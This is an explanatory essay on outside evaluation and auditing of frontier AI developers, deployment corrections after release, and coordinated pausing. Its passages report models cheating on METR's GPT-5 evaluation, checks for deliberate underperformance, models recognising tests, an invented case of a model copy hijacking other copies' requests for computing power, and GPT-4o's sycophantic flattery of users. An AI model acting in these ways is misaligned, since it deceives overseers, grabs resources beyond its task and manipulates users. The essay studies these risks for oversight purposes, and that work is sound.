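- **AL1:** The evaluator can query the model and gets minimal information about it. This might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
- **AL2:** The evaluator can also see output probabilities and some internals, train the model further and get substantial information. This might suit a significant jump in capability.
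- **AL3:** The evaluator has full access to the internals and comprehensive information. This might suit an even larger jump, or a case in which the decision to release depends on the results.

If Anderljung and colleagues are right that the results of scrutiny before release should always inform whether and how a developer releases a model, the last condition could call for AL3 for almost any important release. Yet Charnock and colleagues also think AL1 matches what the EU's code of practice calls "best practice", one of its standards for appropriate access. A developer could use that reading to justify giving examiners very little access.

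The size of a change can be a poor guide to its risk. A scheme that examined only new models would have missed the danger when Company A loosened its limit on use. Scrutiny is disproportionate if a company's most capable model gets no more attention than a routine update.

Before and during training, outside examiners can make their own forecasts of a new model's abilities, partly by studying its training data. They can also check whether the developer is keeping its safety promises and whether its security is strong enough to prevent theft of the weights before release. Problems may be easier to fix at this stage, but examiners have to see plans that the company guards closely.

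Shortly before release, examiners can simulate misuse and attack the safeguards. The developer may still be changing the model, so the version examiners test may differ from the one the public gets. After release, examiners can look for abilities that users have uncovered with new prompts or tools, and study the model's effects on people. Their findings might lead the developer to tighten its safeguards or withdraw the model.

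### Who chooses, pays and publishes

A developer can influence its examiners by choosing them, paying them, setting their questions, deciding what they can see or controlling what happens to their findings. Anderljung and colleagues say the developer must give up some control over each of these. Access matters most because whoever grants it can prevent the examination altogether.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's terms for outside assessors. OpenAI offers to pay all of them and says that payment never depends on the results, though some decline the money. All of them sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, to protect secrets and check facts.

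OpenAI also published extracts from its contracts. These treat an unreleased model's outputs, and anything an assessor discovers by using the model, as OpenAI's confidential information. An assessor who found a serious danger before release would therefore need OpenAI's written permission to tell the public. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the extracts, because readers can now take these restrictions into account when they judge the assessors' reports.

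Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full report on a biological test might help an attacker. But a developer could ask for the right to remove specific kinds of dangerous or commercial detail without also asking to approve the whole report. The scrutiny isn't independent if the developer can suppress an unwelcome conclusion or drop an examiner who criticizes it without explanation.

Separating payment from results solves only part of the problem, because an assessor may still want to be invited back. Refusing payment doesn't fully solve it either. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models, and it also uses these models for its own research and engineering. An article in Tech Policy Press proposed that developers pay into a common fund for assessments, perhaps started by the Frontier Model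 Forum, an industry body. The companies would still choose their examiners unless the fund had managers they did not control, and each developer would still control access.

Developers also help set the standards for outside evaluations. OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which recommends ways to design these evaluations. OpenAI's experience is useful to evaluators, but other people should have at least as much say in the standards for examining the company.

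### Time, money and knowledge

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues recommended at least six months of outside scrutiny before the release of a frontier model. OpenAI had spent six months evaluating GPT-4. Under the EU's code, 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations. But Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluators UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually have no time to build new tests or repeat failed ones.

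A six-month examination would be hard to fit into the current pace of releases. In 2026, Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in about five months, so a six-month examination of Fable 5 would have ended after its second successor came out. Developers could help by letting examiners start on earlier versions during training. Rushing still has dangers, and Anderljung and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose hurried certification contributed to two fatal crashes.

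Some tests cost too much for outsiders to run. Before releasing the downloadable model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a criminal might achieve. It then asked outside assessors to review its methods and results, because few organisations could have repeated the work. The review took several weeks. OpenAI made some of the changes the assessors suggested and published its reasons for rejecting others. This is a sensible use of limited resources, although the assessors depended on the evidence OpenAI gave them.

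No single team has all the necessary expertise. Someone who can measure a model's programming skill may know nothing about growing a virus, and some knowledge of biological weapons exists only within governments. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want governments to lend their experts and to fund training outside the companies. A biological risk assessment by people who have never worked with pathogens would be a clear warning sign.

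Many people with the right knowledge have ties to developers. Researchers at private firms wrote 37 of the 66 papers in Bucknall and Trager's sample, and companies and universities collaborated on another ten. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave too few competent examiners. A better rule would require examiners to disclose their ties and each team to include people without any.

### Scoring METR's evaluation of GPT-5

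In August 2025, METR published an evaluation of whether OpenAI's GPT-5, or models soon to follow it, might escape human control with catastrophic consequences. *Progress Report* (2025) describes how METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning. METR concluded that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, but it caught the model cheating many times. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions meant to rule out reasons the results might be misleading.

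According to METR's Lucas Sato, the material METR left out of the published report included details of the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR gave OpenAI on 1 August, six days before GPT-5's release. Sato wrote that none of these omissions affected the conclusions.

Anderljung and colleagues provide no scoring scale, so the table uses a simple one. An evaluation scores 2 if it largely met a requirement, 1 if it partly met it and 0 if it failed to meet it.

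| Requirement | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 1 | METR could study the model's reasoning, but relied on OpenAI's answers for facts it could not check |
| Searching attitude | 2 | METR looked for deliberate underperformance and found cheating |
| Proportionality | 1 | OpenAI arranged outside tests of several dangers, but decided itself when deeper access was necessary |
| Independence | 1 | METR took no payment, but OpenAI reviewed the report before publication |
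| Resources | 1 | OpenAI supplied free use of its models, but had only six days to act on the interim report |
| Expertise | 2 | METR kept to its speciality, and other organisations tested other dangers, such as hacking |

Adding up the scores would be misleading, because a weakness in one row can undermine another. METR searched well, but only through what OpenAI let it see. The checklist also depends on OpenAI. METR said that OpenAI's answers had increased its confidence in the results, so part of its conclusion rests on the developer's own account. The checklist is still better than nothing, because it makes a company commit to specific statements that a later leak or investigation could prove false.

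When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently without the usual guardrails. METR could also read the model's unedited reasoning, and OpenAI updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk. But METR again worked under a confidentiality agreement, and METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post. A legal check is justified because METR had received sensitive information, but approval by communications staff is harder to justify because their job includes protecting the company's reputation.

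## Carrying out a third-party audit

METR tested what GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could do. An outside auditor could also check whether OpenAI is organised to act on a bad result, or whether a hospital can rely on a product built on one of its models. These questions need separate answers because a well-run company can still release a dangerous model, and using a good model in a product it doesn't suit can cause harm.

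In *Auditing large language models* (2023), Mökander, Schuett and colleagues proposed a separate audit for each question. Only Schuett, among the four authors, was on GovAI's staff, though Mökander did part of the research on a paid fellowship there.

### Company, model and application

| Audit | Question | What the auditor examines | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Is the company well governed? | How it develops models, manages risk and assigns responsibility | Highest: staff, premises, internal documents, training data |
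| Model | Is the model safe? | Performance, response to unexpected prompts, leaks of training data, truthfulness | Medium: the model and its training data |
| Application | Is this product safe? | Whether its purpose is legal and suits the model, and how it affects people | Lowest: often only what goes in and comes out |

In a governance audit, the auditor also compiles a dated record of how the company designed, trained and tested the model, so that later auditors can trace a fault to a decision. An application audit continues after release, because a product's effects can change as people find new uses for it. Mökander and colleagues would make governance and model audits compulsory for companies that develop large language models, and use application audits more selectively.

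Each audit produces findings that the other auditors need. Suppose a start-up uses Company A's Model A to summarise patients' records for doctors. The findings might travel like this:

1. The governance auditor confirms that Company A has written down which uses it intends and which it forbids.
2. The model auditor reports that Model A often drops details from long texts.
3. The application auditor checks that medical summaries are a permitted use and that the start-up has dealt with the problem, perhaps by splitting long records into parts.
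4. After release, the start-up's logs show that the product still misreads some abbreviations. Company A receives the logs and retrains the model or warns its other customers.
5. At the next governance audit, the auditor checks that Company A has a routine for using such reports.

If Company A keeps the model audit to itself, the application auditor doesn't know which weakness to look for. Mökander and colleagues expect the full governance report to go only to the company's managers and directors. They want regulators and product makers to receive selected evidence from it, and the public to see at least a summary of each application audit.

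They don't think any of these audits can show that a model is safe or ethical in general. A test may not measure the quality it is named after. TruthfulQA, for example, has 817 questions on 38 subjects, including health and politics, but a model that does well on it could still be wrong about drug doses. A company also has to guard against every weakness, while an attacker needs only one. And some harms don't come from a fault that an auditor could find. If a model is good enough to put translators out of work, the remedy is more likely to be political.

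The lack of settled standards is a more basic problem, because an auditor can check compliance only against a rule. Mökander and colleagues therefore combined compliance checks with open-ended searches for risk. They listed private firms, government agencies, industry bodies, nonprofits and international organisations as possible auditors, but did not choose among them. This is a large gap in the proposal, because the same procedure could produce a thorough audit or a worthless one depending on who carried it out. A private firm may adapt faster, but it depends on the developer's goodwill for future business. A government agency would be more independent, though probably slower, and other countries might not accept its judgement.

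### Whether a company follows its own policy

An auditor can check a developer against its own safety framework before anyone has agreed on wider standards. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) worked out how an outsider could review whether a company follows its framework. The GovAI-led team included people from METR, SaferAI and other organisations. Twelve companies had published frameworks by May 2025, and two, Anthropic and G42, had committed to commissioning such reviews.

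None of the obvious reviewers has all the necessary skills. The "Big Four" accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) can check compliance and protect secrets but know little about frontier AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know the models, but they were small and had never done a compliance review. Homewood and colleagues also considered consultants, law firms, security auditors and firms that audit ordinary AI products. They favour a team, for instance an accounting firm that hires an evaluator as a subcontractor.

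The reviewers can draw on four kinds of evidence:

- **Structural:** organisation charts, board minutes and public statements, which show who is supposed to decide what.
- **Procedural:** internal reports, written procedures and approval emails, which show how the company means to carry out its promises.
- **Operational:** staff interviews, meetings and walkthroughs, in which the reviewer follows a task from start to finish to see what people really do.
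- **Technical:** test results, system logs and the reviewer's own tests, which show whether a safeguard exists and works.

Technical evidence is the most convincing and usually the most damaging if it leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 third-party security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020, though the count covers far more than reviewers. Attackers do target AI evaluators. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models through METR's account and used a substantial amount of its credits. In May, others tried to reach internal data through a system that METR had partly exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A developer can reduce the danger by showing documents in a supervised room and dividing the work so that no single reviewer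 sees everything.

Interviews have a different weakness. Staff may hold back because they fear their managers, worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement or stand to gain from a release. Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous interviews, protection for whistleblowers and a clear explanation of what staff may tell the reviewer.

A reviewer could grade each promise in the framework as written, which requires few resources but leaves a lot to interpretation. The company could instead first break its promises down into controls, which are specific measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. For example, if the company has promised to keep a safety case accurate after release, the controls might include naming two people to monitor it and reviewing the possible threats every quarter. A reviewer could also grade how mature a process is on a five-level scale, but Homewood and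 colleagues think this probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs.

Reviewers normally test a random selection of controls, so they can miss failures. Suppose Company A has 40 controls, two of which don't work, and the reviewer tests ten. The chance that the selection includes neither of the faulty ones is:

30/40 × 29/39 ≈ 0.56

So the reviewer would more likely than not find nothing wrong. Testing 30 of the 40 would cut the chance of missing both to about 6%, but take roughly three times the work. It would make more sense to test every control whose failure could be catastrophic and sample the rest.

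### Turning a clause into a question

The 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework stated that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. Homewood and colleagues quote this as an optional clause that a company could make firmer. Anthropic would comply whether or not it consulted experts, so a verdict of "compliant" would give readers no information. The reviewer should report that the clause can't be tested as written.

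Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing such clauses with commitments that apply under stated conditions. Suppose the clause read, "If tests cannot rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, at least two outside experts will comment in writing before we decide." The reviewer could then ask a question with a definite answer: did two outside experts send written comments before the decision in every such case during the past year?

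The reviewer needs the test results for all the models the company assessed that year, not only for the cases in which it says the condition applied. Otherwise the company could leave out an awkward case. The reviewer also needs the dated record of each decision and the experts' comments, and should contact the experts directly to confirm what they saw and when. If there were three cases in the year, the verdicts might be as follows.

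| What the reviewer finds | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Two experts commented before the decision in all three cases | Compliant |
| In one case, an expert's comments arrived a day after the decision | Partly compliant |
| The company consulted nobody in any of the cases | Noncompliant |
| Managers remember phone calls with experts, but nobody kept a record | Noncompliant on written comments; consultation itself unproven |
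| The company withholds the test results, so the reviewer cannot tell how many cases there were | Cannot determine |

Even "compliant", the best verdict, means only that the company met the requirements of the clause. A reviewer might have to give that verdict even after noticing that the company chose two friendly experts, gave them an afternoon to read the assessment and ignored their comments.

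A company whose safety framework promises little can easily comply with it, and may look better in a compliance review than a company that promises a lot and misses some of it. Homewood and colleagues therefore distinguish compliance from adequacy, which is whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, and leave adequacy to separate reviews. This division is sensible for reviewers, but customers and journalists may read "compliant" as "safe", so a published result should include a prominent note that the reviewers did not assess the framework's adequacy.

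### A modest review or a thorough one

Homewood and colleagues set out three versions of a compliance review, and companies can mix them.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an evaluator | Big Four firm and several kinds of specialist |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, with staff interviews | All four kinds |
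| Method | Grade the framework as written | A few controls | Detailed controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company falls short | It delays nothing | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain actions until it complies in a wider set of key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Yearly | Yearly |

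In the two fuller versions, customers, industry bodies and government agencies would receive more information than the public. Similarly, nuclear operators can disclose that the World Association of Nuclear Operators carried out a review, while the findings stay confidential.

Homewood and colleagues think that leading developers could manage either the minimalist or the more ambitious version as their first review. The minimalist version has little value except as practice for later reviews. An accounting firm could read Company A's organisation charts and board minutes and approve a set of vague promises. Company A could then announce that it had been reviewed, which might reassure customers who did not know how little the firm had checked.

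The more ambitious version could change what the company does, because staff can contradict the paperwork in interviews and the company has to delay an action, such as a release, until it has fixed the most important failures. But the company could still act only on the findings it agrees with. It would be better to decide in advance which failures will delay which actions, and to let someone other than the managers responsible for the release judge whether the company has fixed the failures.

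### How much confidence an audit deserves

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to help readers tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. The lead author, Miles Brundage, works at the research organisation AVERI. Four of the 48 authors were at GovAI and three at METR. The paper says that its authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it.

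The assurance levels describe how much readers can rely on an audit's conclusions. They don't rate the company's safety, so a high-level audit could show with high confidence that a developer is careless. They also differ from Charnock and colleagues' three access levels, which describe what an evaluator can see of a model and do with it. Better access helps an audit reach a higher assurance level, but the auditors must also examine the company's security, computing hardware and decisions.

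Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI in general. They want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. At that level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important, but this would require much better ways of checking what the company does with its computers and models.

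This proposal is broader than the compliance reviews of 2025, because auditors would compare a company's conduct with regulations and the industry's best practice as well as with its own policies. That partly answers the objection about weak policies, although best practice may be weak too in a young industry. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change. Otherwise, a yearly review of a developer that releases several models a year would be out of date for most of the year.

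All this would take many more auditors than there are now. Demand is also growing, because the companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026 pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors and creating an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation from firms that do poor work. It would be modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of public companies. They also want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard contract terms so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. These safeguards would shrink the supply of auditors at first, because so many experts have ties to developers.

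### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the risks from its own models, and METR has reviewed several of them without always accepting the company's case. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) then published an updated review alongside the original and expected Anthropic to make corresponding changes to the public report. A review can therefore lead a company to revise its argument even when the reviewer cannot require it to.

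On 20 October 2026, METR published its review of another section, from Anthropic's August 2026 report. The section dealt with misalignment, or models pursuing unintended aims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) based its argument on the claims that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that they were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed, and that safeguards were likely to limit the harm from less pervasive kinds. The report also listed ways this could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believed.

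For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any of the text, but it removed nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after its feedback without altering their conclusions.

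Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

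METR's reviewers accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found much of the support for it too weak, and the reason they did find convincing will become weaker as models improve. A headline that METR agreed with Anthropic would therefore be accurate but misleading. The audit's most useful result in this case was its criticism of the evidence. A pass-or-fail result, or a published summary that gave only the level of risk, would have hidden that criticism.

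The review also tested adequacy more than compliance. Jurkovic and colleagues judged whether Anthropic's argument held up, which is harder than checking whether the company had followed a procedure. Because they worked from a single document, they could find gaps in the reasoning but were unlikely to discover a problem that Anthropic had missed or left out. AAL-1 already describes the best current practice, so this kind of review probably falls short of it.

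METR has had much deeper access on other occasions. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR staff use their most capable internal models, read the models' unedited reasoning and see confidential information about how the companies used and monitored AI. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team that reviewed the misalignment section had started earlier, under the previous access terms.

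Two reports in November showed what the new terms could achieve. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. A compliance review should produce findings like this, since a company's promises often depend on whether it has reached a threshold.

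The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covered how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers had to take more on trust than in October, even though the evaluators knew more.

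Before these reports came out, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra considers it premature to talk of "auditing" because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify and nobody has settled how to measure that risk. Cotra would have outsiders investigate as scientists do and let others check their reasoning, which would also expose evaluators who were too friendly to companies or did poor work. The argument is strong for questions on which experts disagree, such as whether a model is hiding its aims. It applies less well to compliance questions like the one about expert comments, which a competent accountant could answer from dated records.

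Other critics doubt that METR can hold Anthropic to account. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that it lacks the independence, staff and authority to do so. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. In the 2026 reviews, METR's staff twice found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and said so publicly, which is some evidence that METR is not too close to the company to criticise it. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR lacks the legal powers of a bank supervisor and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 less than three weeks after the October review, and METR had no power to make it address the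 criticisms first.

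## Correcting a model after release, and pausing development

An audit covers a model as it was at the time. After release, people put the model to new uses, connect it to new software and discover abilities that nobody tested, while the developer keeps updating it. In 2023 O'Brien and colleagues worked out how a developer should respond when a released model turns out to be dangerous. The paper came from IAPS, although the ASPIRE paper, published less than two months later, lists O'Brien as affiliated with GovAI.

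### Why dangers appear after release

Tests miss some dangers that are present at release, because testing methods are new and no team can try every use of a general-purpose model. Test settings are simpler than the real world and may leave out other companies' AI agents or a determined criminal. A model that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over. Some harms also develop over time, for example as criminals invent new kinds of misuse.

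Other dangers arise only later, as they did with Model A, when users find better prompts or connect the model to new tools. Developers also release small updates, and may test these less thoroughly than a new model. Such changes can happen much faster than training a model from scratch, which takes months, so developers can't anticipate them all in tests before the original release.

### The tools and the plan

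O'Brien and colleagues group the possible corrections into five kinds, which a developer can combine. The last column of the table adds the main weakness of each.

| Correction | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block an account, or serve only approved customers | A blocked user may return under another name |
| Limit frequency | Cap prompts per hour, or the number of applications | One dangerous answer may be enough |
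| Restrict capabilities or features | Filter answers, stop customers training the model further | Users may find ways round a filter |
| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, cut off web browsing and other tools | A ban works only if the developer knows who its customers are |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model, cut the power, delete it | Customers' products may stop working |

The right choice depends on the danger. A cap on the number of prompts could slow someone producing disinformation in bulk, but would do little to stop a user who needs a single design for a virus. A filter on the model's answers suits that case better.

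A developer has to prepare these tools before it needs them. The plan in *Deployment corrections* has four stages, adapted from computer security: prepare, monitor and analyse, execute, and recover. In the first stage, the developer lists the threats, sets a trigger for each and decides who may act. One trigger might be evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous pathogen. The developer would then call an emergency meeting, keep the model running only for customers whose safety depends on it, and move everyone else to an older model.

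During monitoring, the developer retests the model, watches how people use it and follows users' complaints and the news. It has to set its alarms carefully, because staff who see many false alarms start to ignore them. Another of the paper's invented cases shows how an alarm can lag. Model D starts giving answers unrelated to users' questions, at first in about 15% of cases. People see only a tenth of these answers, since software handles the rest, so users can mark just 1.5% of all answers as unsatisfactory:

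0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015

An automatic limit cuts off most customers when 3% of answers are unsatisfactory. If the 3% is a share of all answers, the limit takes effect only when the fault has doubled to 30%, about an hour later.

In the invented case, staff have concluded by five in the morning that they are dealing with a hack, but they don't know its cause, and the chief executive is asleep. The head of the security team shuts Model D down without further permission, as the plan allows. The team learns only afterward that the model itself was responsible. One copy, which a user had asked to develop an antiviral drug, had hijacked requests to other copies to get more computing power. O'Brien and colleagues compare the shared authority to shut down a model to the cord that any worker on Toyota's production line can pull to stop the line, and they let each company decide how widely to share that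 authority.

In the execution stage, the developer contains the harm and then fixes its cause. Closing the user's account is quick, but it doesn't help if the user has already circulated the pathogen design. Retraining the model not to produce another may take much longer. In the recovery stage, the developer investigates why its earlier tests missed the problem, and ideally has outsiders test the repair before restoring the model. The model should stay offline if no repair is good enough.

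### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI went through most of these stages in 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic. The model flattered ChatGPT's users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the cause was probably a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One was training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together the changes weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy.

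Before the launch, some expert testers warned OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, because it had no launch test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The user trial was a poor check on whether the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings, among other measures, in such trials, so the trial partly measured the same approval that the training had rewarded.

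| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | Released the update in stages over two days |
| 26–27 April | Watched early use and feedback, and concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was misbehaving |
| Late on 27 April | Changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm |
| 28 April | Began returning all users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours |
| 2 May | Published a detailed account |

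The change to the instructions contained the problem while OpenAI prepared the slower remedy. The correction was easier because OpenAI had a working earlier version and controlled every copy of the new one. Even so, about four days passed between the full release and the end of the rollback, in a product with 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A model that gave useful advice on weapons could do a great deal of harm in that time.

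Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against OpenAI's own published guide to how its models should act. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good, and to announce small updates. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. The programmer Simon Willison, who had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, compared the second to a good report on a computer outage (Willison (2025)). But OpenAI's list of improvements did not include a trigger for withdrawing a bad update. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers set such triggers in advance.

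### Why shutdown is expensive, and sometimes impossible

Companies have withdrawn models quickly when few people depended on them. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive posts, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that invented facts, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be more hesitant to withdraw a model once other businesses have built products on it. Switching off a model that an emergency service uses to sort calls, for example, could lead to deaths.

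The main remedy is a fallback, which could be an older model, ordinary software or people doing the work by hand. Customers have to arrange it in advance and keep it working, and some won't. An older model may also fail at the task, for example because it can't handle documents as long as the customer's. In a few settings, such as decisions about launching nuclear weapons, it would be wiser not to depend on the model at all.

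A developer that has promised customers 99.9% availability has a reason to restore a dangerous model too soon. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that such contracts include exceptions for emergencies, and suggest that developers could pool their losses from withdrawn models, as shipowners do in mutual insurance clubs. The pool would need rules against free riders, since careless developers would otherwise draw on it more often than careful ones. A developer with a good response plan might also be tempted to release a model before it is ready and count on fixing it later, although O'Brien and colleagues regard prevention as the better protection.

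None of these tools works on published or stolen copies of the weights, which the developer can't recall. A leak can also endanger other companies' models. In another of the paper's invented cases, someone leaks the weights of a rival's model, and its users learn how to get dangerous answers from Model C, which its developer had kept private. The developer has to shut down Model C for everyone, including approved customers, because attackers could use the leaked model to break into those customers' accounts.

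Heim suggests that cloud computing companies might still be able to identify and cut off a customer running a dangerous copy of a large model, because serving such a model to many people takes computing power that few organisations own. This would do little to stop someone running a smaller model on their own machines.

### Pausing together

A correction to one company's model also leaves similar models at other companies untouched. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed in 2023 that one developer's discovery of a dangerous capability should lead the others to pause too. Both were at GovAI, Alaga on a research fellowship. Their scheme has five steps:

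1. Company A, or an outside body, tests Model A for dangerous capabilities.
2. Model A fails. Company A stops training it, doesn't release it and stops work on similar models. It also restricts similar models already in use and holds back related research.
3. Other developers receive notice and do the same with their own similar models.
4. Company A secures Model A against theft, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer, perhaps with an auditor's help.
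5. Work resumes when the models meet a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The pause depends on a test result, unlike the six-month halt that the Future of Life Institute called for in a 2023 open letter. It would give researchers time to study an actual dangerous model, and would stop a careless rival from pulling ahead in the meantime. Developers would also have a reason to share safety research, because a rival's failed test would stop their own work. Alaga and Schuett acknowledged that they had no empirical evidence for these benefits.

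They described four versions. The last column of the table gives the risk under American competition law, as assessed in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026).

| Version | What makes developers pause | Who decides when they resume | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer | Low |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties | The developers together | High |
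| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | The auditor | Lower than for an agreement, but real |
| Legal requirement | A regulator with the power to fine | The regulator | Largely removed |

Alaga and Schuett liked voluntary pausing least, because a developer under commercial pressure could ignore it. The response to the open letter supports their concern, since it attracted tens of thousands of signatures but, as Felstead notes, no company paused. Alaga and Schuett thought developers should eventually face a legal requirement, and considered the mutual auditor the best compromise until then. In 2023 they knew of only one organisation that could act as the auditor, ARC Evals, now METR.

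### Competition law, false alarms and cheating

American courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, but they condemn some kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. A pausing agreement could fall into this group because competitors would be promising not to develop or sell certain products. Safety may not be a defence, since the Supreme Court once rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public. European law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition.

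Alaga and Schuett expected that separate contracts with a third party would avoid this problem, though they stressed that they were not competition law experts. Felstead was less confident, because one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market. The features that make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties, are also evidence of an illegal agreement. A court might eventually accept a pause, but a company's lawyers could still advise against risking years of litigation. A law requiring developers to stop would remove most of the risk, but Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to pass one.

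Developers also have to agree on what counts as failing a test. Alaga and Schuett left the danger threshold open, along with the question of which models are similar enough to stop. These are large gaps, because the scheme spreads every mistake to the whole industry. Suppose five developers each test four models a year, and each round of tests has an independent 2% chance of wrongly finding a dangerous capability. A developer that paused only for its own results would face this chance of a needless pause each year:

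1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.08

Under the scheme, a false alarm at any of the five stops all of them:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but let more of the dangerous models through. A second team could repeat a failed test before anyone else had to stop, though this would delay the response to a real danger.

Developers can also cheat, by training a model to pass the tests or by submitting one version for testing and releasing another. The version of GPT-4 that outsiders tested before release differed from the one OpenAI released, though that alone is not evidence of cheating. Auditors could keep their questions secret, and a cloud company could check a digital fingerprint of the weights to confirm that the released model is the one the auditors tested. The fingerprint changes with every update, so each update would need a new check. A developer could also manipulate its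 results to trigger a pause that holds back its competitors.

Alaga and Schuett thought a pause was unlikely to let Chinese companies catch up, partly because they expected pauses to be short and American export controls to slow China down. That argument is weaker now that the best downloadable models, including Chinese ones, are only months behind. A four-month pause that didn't include Chinese developers could erase most of the lead.

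Anthropic took up the idea in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, saying that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wanted the pause to cover several countries, and noted that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. It also said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. The offer commits Anthropic to very little until there is a way to verify a pause.

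### Reporting without pausing

Developers can warn each other of a danger without agreeing to stop work. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out what developers should report and to whom. Two of its ten authors, Anderljung and Heim, were GovAI researchers, and Kolt worked on the paper at Google DeepMind.

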